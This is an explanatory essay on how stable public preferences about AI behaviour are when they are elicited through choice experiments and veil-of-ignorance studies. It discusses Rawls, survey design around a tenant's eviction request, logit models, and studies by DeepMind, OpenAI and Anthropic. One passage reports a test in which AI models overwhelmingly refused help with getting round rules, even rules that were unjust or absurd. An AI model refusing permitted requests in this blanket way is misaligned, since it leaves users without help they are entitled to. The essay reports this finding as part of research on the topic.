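# How stable are public preferences about AI behaviour when they are gathered through hypothetical choice experiments?

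## What a stable preference is, and how it differs from a considered one

Researchers often study how the public thinks an AI system should behave by running a choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between described options whose features the researcher varies. An item might describe a user, what the user asks an AI assistant to do and who could suffer from it, and then offer two possible replies. By varying these details between items, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects people's choices. The method suits contested requests, which are those where reasonable people disagree about whether an AI system should help, refuse, warn or do something else.

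Most studies of this kind use one-shot elicitation, in which each person answers each question once. In repeated elicitation, the same person answers the same question on two or more occasions. Researchers have done this with choices about which patient should receive a donor kidney. Apparently nobody has yet done it with veil-of-ignorance choices about contested requests, in which people choose a rule without knowing which position they will occupy under it. Much of the evidence on the stability of those choices therefore comes from related subjects.

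Suppose a survey describes a father who asks an AI assistant to help him read the private messages on his fifteen-year-old daughter's phone. One respondent says on Monday that the assistant should help, and on Thursday that it should refuse. She may have misread the question or clicked the wrong button on one of those days. A quarrel with her son on Monday morning may have affected her first answer. Perhaps she finds the case for helping and the case for refusing about equally strong, so a small influence can change her answer. Perhaps she changed her mind on Wednesday, after a colleague described growing up with a parent who read everything. Or she may never have had a view, and made up an answer each time because the form required one.

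A third survey would only partly distinguish these explanations. If her answer on Monday was a slip, or if she has really changed her mind since, she should say "refuse" again. If mood explains the switch, her answer will follow her mood. Her answers would vary both if she found the case close and if she had no view at all, so the researcher has to change the case to tell these two apart. If the researcher adds that a stranger has been writing to the daughter, a person who found the matter close should move fairly reliably towards helping.

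Which explanation is right matters to anyone writing rules for an assistant. Slips add noise, but a larger sample reduces its effect. A change of mind suggests that Monday's answer was premature, and that other people might change their answers in the same way if they heard what she heard. If most respondents have no view, the published percentages depend on the questionnaire as much as on the public.

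Researchers can count how often people repeat their answers. Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match their most frequent answer, so someone who answers "help" eight times and "refuse" twice scores 80%. Repeat agreement is the share of people who give the same answer when asked a question twice, or the share of answer pairs that match. Model stability, a more indirect measure, is the extent to which statistical models fitted to one person's answers on different days make the same predictions. None of these measures how much thought people put into their answers.

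### What makes a judgment considered

The philosopher John Rawls dealt with a version of this problem in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted to test moral principles against people's judgments about particular cases, using only what he called considered judgments. The person judging must face no punishment for the verdict and gain nothing from it. She must have looked into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to put their side. She must also feel certain of her judgment, and must not have reached it by consciously applying an ethical principle, because it would then be useless for testing that principle.

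A choice experiment consists of hypothetical cases. Rawls excluded all judgments on such cases because he wanted judgments on problems that people knew and had had a chance to think about. A choice experiment also risks hypothetical bias, the difference between what people choose in an imagined case and what they choose when the consequences are real.

He also required judgments to be stable, both over time and across competent judges. If the judges decided similar cases one way one day and another way the next, none of those judgments counted. Nor did they count if a third of the judges decided one way, a third decided the opposite way and the rest did not know. Read strictly, this requirement excludes all contested requests, because those are the ones reasonable people disagree about. A survey researcher can still use the part about repetition, and test whether the same person judges the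 same case the same way on different days.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) used a shorter list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that a considered judgment comes from someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. That person is reasonably well informed, is not scared or upset, and does not stand to gain or lose. Rawls was also willing to discard judgments made with hesitation. A shorter reference entry, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, lists instability over time as a reason to drop a judgment at the outset.

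Some philosophers object to discarding hesitant judgments. The encyclopedia's example is a person with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. Discarding the hesitant judgments would leave only the far-right ones to build on. A survey team that drops every respondent who ticks "not sure" could make the same mistake.

A workable standard for surveys is less demanding than the one Rawls set in 1951. Under this standard, a considered view is one that a person still holds after getting relevant information, hearing opposing reasons and having time to think. The cases can be hypothetical, and two people can hold opposite considered views about the same request.

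For Rawls, considered judgments were only a starting point. He described going back and forth between judgments and general principles until they fit. He treated some judgments, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as "provisional fixed points" that any theory of justice must fit. He thought people were much less sure about the correct distribution of wealth and authority, and that a principle might guide them there. When a principle and a judgment conflict, a person can revise either. The woman in the survey might notice that her Monday answer conflicts with her belief that nobody should read another person's letters without permission. She can make an exception for parents or change her answer about the father. Rawls called the state in which principles and judgments agree reflective equilibrium. In its wide form, which he favoured, a person also weighs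 rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant background theories. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete so large a task.

Rawls added that this equilibrium "is not necessarily stable", because a new case or argument can upset it. In 1951 he had required a judgment to be stable before it counted, but by 1971 he accepted that even careful reflection might not make judgments stable.

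### Choosing without knowing one's place

The veil of ignorance comes from the same book. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their class, wealth, abilities or what they valued in life. He reasoned that a man who knows he is rich may find it rational to call taxes for welfare unjust, while a man who knows he is poor will probably propose the opposite. People who don't know their own position can't tailor the principles to suit it. In a survey version, the respondent would choose a rule about parents and phones without knowing whether she will be the father, the daughter or the company that runs the assistant.

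She would not be much like the people in Rawls's original position, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes them as "artificial persons" with a role in a thought experiment. Rawls relied on this when critics objected that it was psychologically impossible to choose under so much ignorance. His veil is "thick" because the parties lack particular facts about their society as well as about themselves. Utilitarian writers such as John Harsanyi use a "thin" veil, behind which the chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person she is. A survey hides less than either veil. It can hide a respondent's position in the case, but it cannot make her forget her religion or temperament, and she still brings her values and recent experiences to the choice.

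Iason Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, applied the device to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that people hold different and reasonable moral views, so building one supposedly true morality into powerful machines would impose some people's values on the rest. He proposed looking for fair principles that people could endorse despite their disagreements. One route starts from values people already share, such as human rights. Another adds up individual views by voting or a similar procedure. The third asks which principles people would choose to regulate AI if they did not know who they were or what belief system they held.

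Gabriel guessed that people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggested that they might insist on opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and a strong version of that principle would require AI to do the most for the worst off. He expected their choices to differ for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system with a role in schools or hospitals.

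These guesses rest on argument rather than data on what people choose, and they leave many contested requests unresolved. For example, a ban on actions that benefit nobody does not rule out helping the father, because he would benefit. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (Westerstrand, 2024) applies the principles Rawls had already derived, beginning with equal basic liberties, rather than going back behind the veil, so its method needs no respondents. Gabriel's question, however, can be put to real people, and DeepMind researchers have since placed participants behind a veil of this kind.

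### Three kinds of stability

Real people's answers can be stable or unstable in several ways. An answer is stable over time if the person repeats it when asked the same question in the same words on a different day, which the woman who switched between Monday and Thursday did not do. Answers can also change with the wording or format of the same case. A respondent may agree that the assistant should help a father "check" his daughter's messages but object when the verb is "spy on", or may choose "help" over "refuse" and then rate helping as unacceptable on a seven-point scale. Gabriel notes that people's preferences and ethical beliefs vary with how a choice is described, and counts this among the obstacles to adding up their views.

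Stability across positions matters once the researcher lifts the veil and respondents learn which position they hold. Suppose a respondent chooses a rule that assistants must refuse to open a child's messages, and then learns that he is the child's father in the scenario. If he chooses the same rule again, he shows reflective endorsement. If he drops it, the veil affected his answer, but he did not stay committed to it.

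An answer can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. Someone might answer "help" to the "check" version and "refuse" to the "spy on" version every week for a year, so that their answers are stable over time but depend on the wording. Someone else might give the same answer to both versions but abandon the rule when she learns her position. A researcher who reports only that 85% of people gave the same answer twice has measured stability over time but not the other kinds.

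According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls called a conception of justice stable, in another sense of the word, if people living under it tend to acquire the desire to act on it. In discussing shared values, Gabriel similarly asks for AI principles that people continue to endorse once they have seen them in practice. Asking the same hypothetical question twice cannot test this kind of stability, because nobody has lived under the rule in the meantime.

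Stability over time is also weak evidence that someone has thought about their answer. A man might tick "refuse" on Monday without reading closely, remember his answer on Thursday and repeat it, and be ticking it out of habit by the fourth survey. His response stability would be 100%, even though he had never considered the father's request.

A considered view can also produce unstable answers. Suppose a woman spends an hour on the question, reads the best arguments on each side, and concludes that the daughter's privacy very slightly outweighs the father's worry. The survey offers only "help" and "refuse", and her slight leaning makes her choose "refuse" 55% of the time, with each answer independent of the last. The chance that two of her answers match is 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%, barely better than chance. Her answers would do poorly on the 1951 stability test, even though she still thinks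 the matter is close and leans towards refusal. If the survey had asked how close she found the choice, her answers would have been quite consistent.

### Preferences held and preferences built

How surprising it is when people's answers change depends on what a preference is. On one account, people already hold preferences, and a survey measures them with some error. On the other, people form their preferences as they answer, using whatever comes to mind, such as the question's wording, the previous question, something in the news or their own earlier answer.

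If people hold their preferences in advance, their repeated answers should vary around a fixed point, which researchers can estimate better by collecting more answers from the same person. Rewording a question without changing the facts should make little difference, and a lasting shift should have a reason. If people instead form their preferences when asked, their answers should depend on the circumstances in which the question is asked. An identical question in an identical setting may well produce the same answer because it gives people much the same information to work from. New wording or a new order of items can produce a different answer, perhaps shifting most respondents in the same direction. High agreement between repeated answers to an identical question is therefore consistent with both accounts, and to distinguish them researchers have to change the wording as well as the day.

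*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) reports two experiments in favour of the constructed account. In the first, 130 people chose which of two groups of hostages to save from kidnappers. Each group appeared as a die with human silhouettes inside its spots, and the two dice always held equal numbers of people. The experimenters marked some participants correct for choosing the die with fewer, more crowded spots, and others for choosing the die with more spots. A control group got no feedback. The feedback stopped after thirty rounds, and the trained participants kept applying the rule they had learned in the twenty test rounds that followed. In the second experiment, the two groups of hostages were unequal in size in the test rounds. Participants kept to the rule when it also saved more lives and preferred the larger group when it did not.

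The paper concludes that people's concept of morality is "continually under construction", but its experiments don't support so strong a claim. In the first experiment, the options didn't differ in what mattered most, the number of lives at stake, so participants had little reason to resist a rule that the experimenters kept marking as correct. When more lives were at stake on one side, participants favoured the larger number, which looks rather like a preference they already had. The test rounds also came immediately after the training, so the result doesn't show what the same people would have chosen a week later.

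Both accounts may be right for different questions. Most people probably hold a view on racial discrimination before any researcher asks, but far fewer will have one on whether an AI assistant should help a father get into his daughter's phone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the ethics of generative AI as an example of a topic on which a person may have no prior judgments. If so, people will form many of their answers about contested requests during the survey, and a change of wording could well shift those answers more than asking again a week later would.

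## Writing choices about contested requests

If people form many of their answers while reading the question, whoever writes it has a good deal of influence over the result. A request from *AI Delphi Experiment*, a panel study of cases on which "thoughtful people genuinely disagree", illustrates this influence. A landlord has filed a complaint in court to start an eviction case, and the tenant asks an AI assistant to draft the formal reply, called an answer, although the facts clearly justify the eviction.

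Some people will think the assistant should help, because anyone taken to court may reply, and a tenant with money would pay a lawyer to do it. Others will object that the assistant would be helping someone who has no case keep hold of another person's property. The study's page compares this with a real lawsuit, Nippon Life Insurance v. OpenAI, in which the insurer assumes that the AI should have refused to help a user draft court papers for a vexatious lawsuit, one brought mainly to harass the other side.

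### Building the item

The request as it stands is too vague for an experiment. "Draft an answer" could mean an honest reply that admits the debt and asks for another month, or it could mean inventing a broken boiler. Respondents who picture different documents are answering different questions, and the same respondent may picture a different document next week. Her answers would then look unstable even if her views had not moved. A fuller version might read:

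> Dana rents a flat from a retired couple who depend on the rent. She has not paid for four months and has no legal excuse. The couple have filed an eviction complaint. If Dana loses the flat soon, she will have to go to a homeless shelter. She explains all this to an AI assistant and asks it to draft an answer to the complaint that makes only true statements but delays the eviction for as long as the law allows. What should the assistant do?

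The replies on offer need the same care, because "redirect" could mean a useful phone number or a lecture:

- **Help:** draft the answer as Dana asked.
- **Help with a warning:** draft it, but tell her that she will probably lose and that delay may add to her debt.
- **Redirect:** decline to draft it, and explain how to find free legal advice or negotiate a moving date.
- **Refuse:** decline to draft it and offer nothing else.

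The researcher then chooses which features of the story to vary.

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes for the tenant | She will go to a shelter | She can move in with her sister |
| Who could be harmed | A retired couple who depend on the rent | A company that owns 3,000 flats |
| Legality | The answer makes only true statements | The answer claims, falsely, that the heating was broken |
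| What the user discloses | She tells the assistant that she has no defence | She asks for the draft and explains nothing |

Four features with two versions each make sixteen stories. A computer should pick the version of each feature at random and independently of the others. If the false claim always appeared with the retired couple, nobody could tell which had put respondents off.

Varying how much Dana discloses can make the item ambiguous. When she explains nothing, the respondent still knows that she owes the rent, but the assistant doesn't. Some respondents will judge what the assistant should do given what it has been told, and others will judge as if it knew everything they know. The item should specify which judgement to make. Otherwise a person could switch readings between sessions, and the researcher would record this as a change of preference.

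A rule can also be legal but unfair. Philosophy of Computing's 2026 newsletter article *Blind Refusal* describes a test in which researchers sent 18 AI models 1,290 requests for help getting round rules. The models overwhelmingly refused, even when the rule was plainly unjust or absurd, or came from someone with no right to impose it. The public may or may not agree with these refusals, and to find out, a survey has to vary whether a rule is fair as well as whether it is legal. Dana's landlord might, for instance, be enforcing a valid lease clause that forbids overnight guests. Each extra feature with two versions doubles the number of stories, so a researcher can't add many.

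### Cases, principles and defaults

A survey can ask about a specific case, such as Dana's, or about a general rule, such as whether assistants should help people who are clearly in the wrong defend themselves in court. *AI Delphi Experiment* asks its panellists about both, across fifteen scenarios.

General rules are quick to collect, but people can agree on the words and mean different things by them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM, a survey that asked English-speaking crowdworkers how they would instruct an AI model to behave. Truthfulness was the most popular request, at 49%. Some respondents meant that the model should cite sources, some that it should follow expert opinion, and others that it should state unpopular views. A person could therefore endorse truthfulness in repeated surveys without revealing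 which of these she meant.

Specific cases make the meaning clear, but the researcher then has to guess the rule behind the answers. Someone who would refuse Dana may object to delay, or may just feel sorry for the retired couple. It makes sense to ask about both the case and the rule, starting with the case. A respondent who has just endorsed a rule may apply it to Dana mechanically, and Rawls wanted to exclude judgments reached that way. It is also safer not to label replies with the names of principles, since the labels may influence the choice.

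Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also found that people distinguish between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if someone asks for it. One respondent wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested", and many of those with mixed feelings about guardrails wanted users to be able to override them after a warning. A choice between two replies can't record a view like that. It is less clear how common such views are, because the paper describes people as drawing the distinction "often" in the abstract but "sometimes" in the findings, and gives no count. The survey question also invited respondents to say how the AI should adapt to different contexts, which must have prompted some of these answers.

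The distinction could still make answers look unstable. A respondent may think that the assistant should warn Dana by default but drop the warning if she says she has already taken advice. If the item doesn't mention advice, he might choose "help with a warning" one week and "help" the next, depending on what he assumes. It would be better to ask him both what the assistant should do when Dana first asks and what it should do if she replies that she understands the risks and wants only the draft.

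The researcher also has to choose between comparisons and ratings. A choice between two replies forces people to weigh one against the other, but a respondent who finds both acceptable looks the same as one who finds both appalling. Rating each reply from 1 to 7 lets respondents show that difference and how strongly they feel. But one person's 5 may be another person's 7, and someone who moves from 5 to 6 between sessions may not have changed her mind. Ranking all four replies yields six comparisons from one story, but it is more work for the respondent and still doesn't show whether even the top-ranked reply was acceptable.

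### Letting people say they cannot decide

Most choice experiments require people to choose one of the alternatives. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested how this affects the results. They recruited two groups of about 60 people online and asked both the same fifteen questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependent children. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also say "flip a coin".

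People who were allowed to flip a coin instead of choosing did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or 30%. The usual ways of handling such answers both give the wrong result. Excluding the coin flips gives the more popular patient in each pair 89% of the remaining answers, compared with 83% in the group that had to choose. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient gives 77%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have gone to the more popular patient if people had been forced to choose, a smaller majority than the 89% among the other answers.

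The statistical test behind this result treats every vote as independent, but about 120 people cast all 1,830 of them, so the reported p-value (below 0.01) overstates the strength of the evidence. Some individual questions still show a striking difference between the groups. On one, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient, but in the group that could opt for a coin flip, 35 of 62 preferred it. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most would rather have flipped a coin.

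The forced answer would probably be very stable, because respondents can easily see which patient drinks less and would see the same thing a week later. A repeated survey could therefore find near-perfect agreement between rounds on a preference that most respondents would have declined to express if given the option.

In a second experiment on why people flip the coin, 132 people each received forty random pairs of patients. The researchers then checked which of several mathematical models best fitted each person who had used the coin at least once. For 27% of these people, it was the model in which people flip when the patients seem about equally deserving. For another 21%, it was one in which they flip when both patients seem highly deserving. These percentages are rough because only twenty answers per person were used to fit the models, but it seems unlikely that everyone is indecisive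 for the same reason.

The effect may be a different size in Dana's case. Many people consider a coin toss a fair way to allocate a single kidney, but it would be a bizarre way to decide whether to draft a legal document, so the option in her case should say "I can't decide". A follow-up can ask whether the replies seem equally good, whether both seem wrong, or whether the respondent needs to know more, and then which way they would lean if the assistant had to act. This gives the researcher the forced choice as well, and shows which respondents chose only when pressed. Some respondents will use "I can't decide" to avoid thinking, which is a reason to offer it to only half the sample and compare the results.

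### From choices to weights

After a few hundred people have each answered several versions of Dana's story, the researcher wants to know how much each feature mattered. The usual tool is the logit model. Each reply has a score, which is the sum of the weights of the features that count for or against it, and a higher score makes people more likely to choose that reply. With two replies, the formula is

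P(help) = e^V(help) / (e^V(help) + e^V(refuse))

where V is the score and e is about 2.718. The Bradley–Terry model, which researchers use to rank chess players or chatbots from the results of paired contests, has the same form, with one score for each competitor. The logit version used here builds the score out of features, so it can also predict answers to stories that nobody has seen yet.

The probability that a respondent chooses "help" depends only on the gap between the two scores. Suppose that helping starts 0.5 ahead of refusing. The prospect of a shelter adds 0.6 to the gap, having a retired couple as landlords subtracts 0.3, and a false claim subtracts 1.5. (These weights are invented. In a real study, a computer finds the weights that make the observed answers most probable.) In the story above, Dana faces a shelter, her landlords are a retired couple and her answer is truthful,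 so the gap is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.8 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. If she wants to lie about the heating, the gap becomes 0.8 − 1.5 = −0.7, and the probability falls to 33%.

The same weight does not always change the probability by the same amount. If the gap in favour of helping had started at 3, the lie would have reduced support only from 95% to 82%. Weights therefore show how each reason shifts the balance, but researchers need the sum of all the weights to predict what people would choose.

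A figure of 69% can arise in very different ways. Perhaps 69% of respondents would always help Dana and the rest never would, in which case nearly all of them would repeat their answers if asked again. Or every respondent may be torn and help 69% of the time. In that case, if each answer is independent of the last, only 57% of people would give the same answer twice (0.69² + 0.31²). Asking each person once produces the same data in both cases, so the model fits both equally well. Distinguishing between them requires asking the same people again.

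When all four replies are on offer, each gets its own score, and the denominator has four terms. The basic model then assumes that a new reply takes support from the existing ones in proportion to their shares, which is probably false here. If "help" has 60% and "refuse" 40%, and "help with a warning" then attracts half of all respondents, the model predicts that "help" will keep 30% and "refuse" 20%. But most of the people who choose the warning would surely have come from "help". More elaborate models relax this assumption but need more data.

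### A choice experiment on AI principles

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied this model to answers from 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Each participant imagined receiving a medical diagnosis, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, with an AI system involved. They then made eleven choices, each between two systems. Each system came with four short descriptions, such as "designed to be fair in operation", drawn at random from a list of eleven ethical principles.

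Privacy had the largest weight, at 0.23, followed by justice and fairness at 0.18 and transparency at 0.16. These weights are relative to solidarity, which was set at zero. Sustainability, at 0.02, was statistically indistinguishable from solidarity. The weights varied somewhat by setting, with fairness ranking first for bank loans and avoiding harm gaining weight in medicine. Participants in China gave privacy and avoiding harm less weight than other participants did.

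These averages predict individual choices very poorly. The fit reported by Carroll and colleagues implies that the basic model gave the system each participant chose a probability of about 51% on (geometric) average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best-fitting model, which sorts people into four groups with different priorities, raises this to about 53%. People may have had firm priorities that differ in ways the models miss, or they may have had hardly any priorities and chosen more or less arbitrarily. Repeated choices could help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports none.

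The largest of the four groups, with 47% of participants, gave a little weight to responsibility and almost none to any other principle. The paper calls these people "ethically disengaged" and suggests that they may trust institutions to oversee AI. Some may, but people who clicked at random to collect their payment would look much the same. If the researchers had repeated two or three of the eleven pairs, random clickers would have contradicted themselves about half the time. Chinese participants were the most likely to be in this group, but they were also the only ones recruited through a different survey company, so the difference may reflect the company more than the country.

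Choosing from a list of principles is also easier than deciding on Dana's request. Privacy and fairness are both good in a product, and a participant who picks one over the other rejects nothing she values very strongly. When she decides about Dana, somebody loses a home or goes without rent. People may think harder about that decision, or find it more difficult and waver more.

### Choosing each question from the last answer

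Sixteen stories are too many for some respondents, and a study with more features would have hundreds. Active learning shortens the survey by having a computer choose each question based on the answers so far. If a respondent has helped Dana whenever she was truthful and refused whenever she lied, the computer can skip further stories that test only honesty. It can instead present one in which honesty conflicts with something else, such as a lie that would keep a family out of a shelter.

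Active learning assumes that a person's earlier answers still reflect their preferences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated respondents for whom this was false and compared two kinds of active learning with randomly chosen questions. Some simulated respondents changed their priorities partway through a survey of up to fifty questions. With five features, the better active learning method usually recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features and a change after twenty or thirty questions, both methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they still relied on answers that no longer applied.

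The better method kept its lead when noise affected only the final answer, as with a slip of the finger, but largely lost it when the weights changed from one question to the next. The lead also shrank or disappeared when respondents reasoned in a way the model didn't allow for, for example by applying an if-then rule when the model was built for a sum of weights. The respondents were simulated, so Keswani and colleagues show what would happen if people behaved in these ways, but not how many people do.

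A more basic drawback of active learning is that it can leave a study of stability with few identical questions to compare across sessions. If a respondent misreads the third question on Monday but not on Thursday, the computer may show her different stories from the fourth question onwards. It is safer to choose a fixed set of stories in advance and give it to everyone in every session. Adaptive questions can follow if there is time.

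### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked the public

Two AI companies have asked the public for rules on a larger scale. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles that the company uses to train a model. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The organisers sought a sample that roughly matched American adults in age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, where they could vote on rules or add their own. The company then trained a model on the result (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*), and Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) described the exercise in a research paper, *Collective Constitutional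 AI*.

Participants voted on general rules, so they could support one rule about helping people and another about avoiding harm without noticing that the two conflict when applied to Dana's request. Anthropic does not appear to have asked anyone to vote on the same rules again.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, meant to inform its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant read between five and twenty prompts on which the ideal behaviour might be subjective, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. Three of the four responses were generated to cover a range of realistic opinions. OpenAI then had one of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most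 of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% is hard to interpret without repeated questions, and OpenAI's report mentions none. Suppose that people comparing two responses pick their real favourite only 80% of the time, through carelessness or doubt. A document that predicted every favourite correctly would then match only 80% of their answers, and rewriting it could not improve the score. If people are almost perfectly consistent, the missing 20% is real disagreement with the rules. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases, because people in the first case would match their own earlier answers only 68% of the time.

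Researchers and AI models turned the participants' rankings and explanations into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review. OpenAI did not check its conclusions with the participants, and it acknowledges that its reading may not match what they meant. It also acknowledges that its methods do not capture how principles shift over time. It has published the data, so another team could recruit new participants and give each of them the same prompts twice.

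## Hiding the respondent's position, then revealing it

One respondent to a survey about Dana's eviction may be a landlord, and another may be behind on rent. Both can see which answer would suit people like them. To weaken the influence of self-interest, a researcher can ask people to choose a rule first and tell them only afterwards which role they have in the case.

Respondents first read what each rule would mean for people in each position it affects. They learn that a computer will assign them one of these positions at random, and they answer a few questions to show they understand. Then they choose a rule, and the computer draws their position. A control group follows the same steps but learns their positions before choosing. If the computer also assigns people to the two groups at random, any difference between the groups' choices, beyond chance, is due to whether people knew their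 position when they chose. To find out whether people keep their choice, the researcher then gives each person a new position, tells them what it is, and asks again.

### The harvesting game

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies of this kind at DeepMind, with 2,508 recruits in the United Kingdom. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees with the help of an AI assistant. The other three players were bots, although the instructions in four of the studies presented them as people. The players' fields ranged from sparse to dense, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus, up to £1.50. (In the basic version, everyone received the full bonus in the end, so nobody lost money by being generous.)

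Participants chose one of two principles for the assistant. Under the maximising principle, it would "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping the players on dense fields. Under the prioritarian principle, which puts the worst off first, it would help the players who started with the sparsest fields. Participants saw a bar chart of the harvests each principle would produce or, in study 3, videos of the assistant at work.

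| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | 209 | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | Basic, with a larger sample | 776 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | Live, with an avatar to steer | 707 | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | Labels instead of descriptions | 196 | No significant effect |

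The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing the prioritarian principle behind the veil with the odds in the control group. If half the control group chose it, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% did so behind the veil, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean 90%. The interval for study 1 is wide, ranging from a moderate effect to a very large one. Studies 2 and 3 are more reliable because they were much larger and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

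In study 5, the researchers kept the bar charts but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B". The result fits the explanation that the wording caused the effect in the other studies, but doesn't prove it, because with only 196 people they could easily have missed a modest effect. The word "disadvantaged" signals which option is the generous one, and people who don't yet know what they would lose by being generous may be more likely to follow that cue. A veil question about Dana would need testing in more than one wording.

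*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), DeepMind's summary for general readers, says that people who didn't know their position preferred to help the disadvantaged in all five versions. That may be true of the choices made behind the veil. But in study 5 those choices did not differ significantly from the control group's, so they can't be attributed to the veil.

Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness matters more in such choices than caution. Earlier researchers often cited caution, since anyone behind a veil may end up in the worst position. In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness in participants' own explanations accounted for 51.2%. But participants wrote these explanations after choosing and seeing the result, and someone who has just told an assistant to help the disadvantaged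 will probably call that fair, whatever her original reason. In study 4, people behind the veil favoured the prioritarian principle even though they knew that the other players were bots, which is hard to explain as fairness to those players.

### Asking again once people know their position

After the harvest, the computer gave each participant a random field for an imaginary second round and asked which principle they would choose. Weidinger and colleagues were mainly interested in people whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the second round. For example, a player might have chosen the prioritarian principle, received help on a sparse field and then moved to a dense one. If she chose the same principle again, the researchers counted this as reflective endorsement.

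In study 2, 66% of such players from the veil group stayed with the prioritarian principle, compared with 30% from the control group. Among players who had chosen the maximising principle and then moved to a sparse field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group chose it again. So choosing behind a veil did not make people stick to their choices in general. Studies 1 and 3 also found more endorsement in the veil group overall. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference, though both were small.

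The gap between 66% and 30% is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because the two percentages describe differently selected people. Control players who chose the prioritarian principle on a sparse field knew they would gain from it, while players behind the veil did not know whether they would. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people would help the worst off whatever their own position, and that the other 70 follow their interests when they know them. In the control group, all 100 choose the prioritarian principle when they have sparse fields, and 30 keep it after moving to dense ones. Behind the veil, the 30 who would help regardless choose it, and perhaps 30 of the others do too, because they don't yet know what their interests are. When these 60 people learn that they will have dense fields, the first 30 keep the principle and the other 30 drop it. Among those who first chose the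 principle, 50% of the veil group and 30% of the control group therefore keep it, although the veil has not made anybody more committed. The actual figure of 66% leaves room for a real effect as well, but its size can't be determined from the percentages alone.

A better comparison would include everyone who moved to a dense field, whatever they had chosen before, and count how many in each group chose the prioritarian principle the second time. The computer assigned groups and new fields at random, so sorting could not explain a difference. Weidinger and colleagues have published their data, so this comparison should be possible.

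The retest also came very soon after the first choice. Studies 1 and 2 each took about eleven minutes, so participants still remembered what they had chosen and may have wanted to look consistent. Only retests on later days can show whether a choice lasts longer. The second round paid no bonus, so participants gave up no money by sticking to a principle.

Some of these results came from small groups. The comparison between the two principles in study 2 used 262 people. In study 3, many players harvested much more or less than their field should have allowed, so the researchers had to exclude 421 of the 707 from the endorsement analysis. They found that people behind the veil who mentioned fairness were more likely to keep their choice, but the three analyses showing this included only 27, 96 and 78 people. In the analysis of 27 people, the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.4 to 51.2.

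### Judging the same case as an outsider

Another way to test a veil is to lift it and ask people to judge the case without giving them a position in it. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments that did this, with over 6,000 participants. One used the footbridge dilemma, in which five people can be saved from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. People in the veil group imagined an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want out of pure self-interest. Pushing gave them a five in six chance of living. They then answered the ordinary question of whether to push, and favoured pushing more often than people who went straight to that question. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a policy choice about self-driving cars and a decision about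 which charity should receive a real donation.

People may have just repeated their earlier answers. The design includes a partial check on this, which *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. In the self-driving car experiment, people in the veil group had a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of nine pedestrians. A control group had these odds reversed, so its members did the same kind of arithmetic without being impartial. The veil group later gave more support to sacrificing the passenger to save the nine. However, the reversed odds give a selfish person a reason to protect the passenger, so the same difference would appear if both groups stuck to their first answers. The 2019 paper rejects anchoring (the pull of an earlier answer or number) as an explanation, but the reversed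 odds alone can't rule it out.

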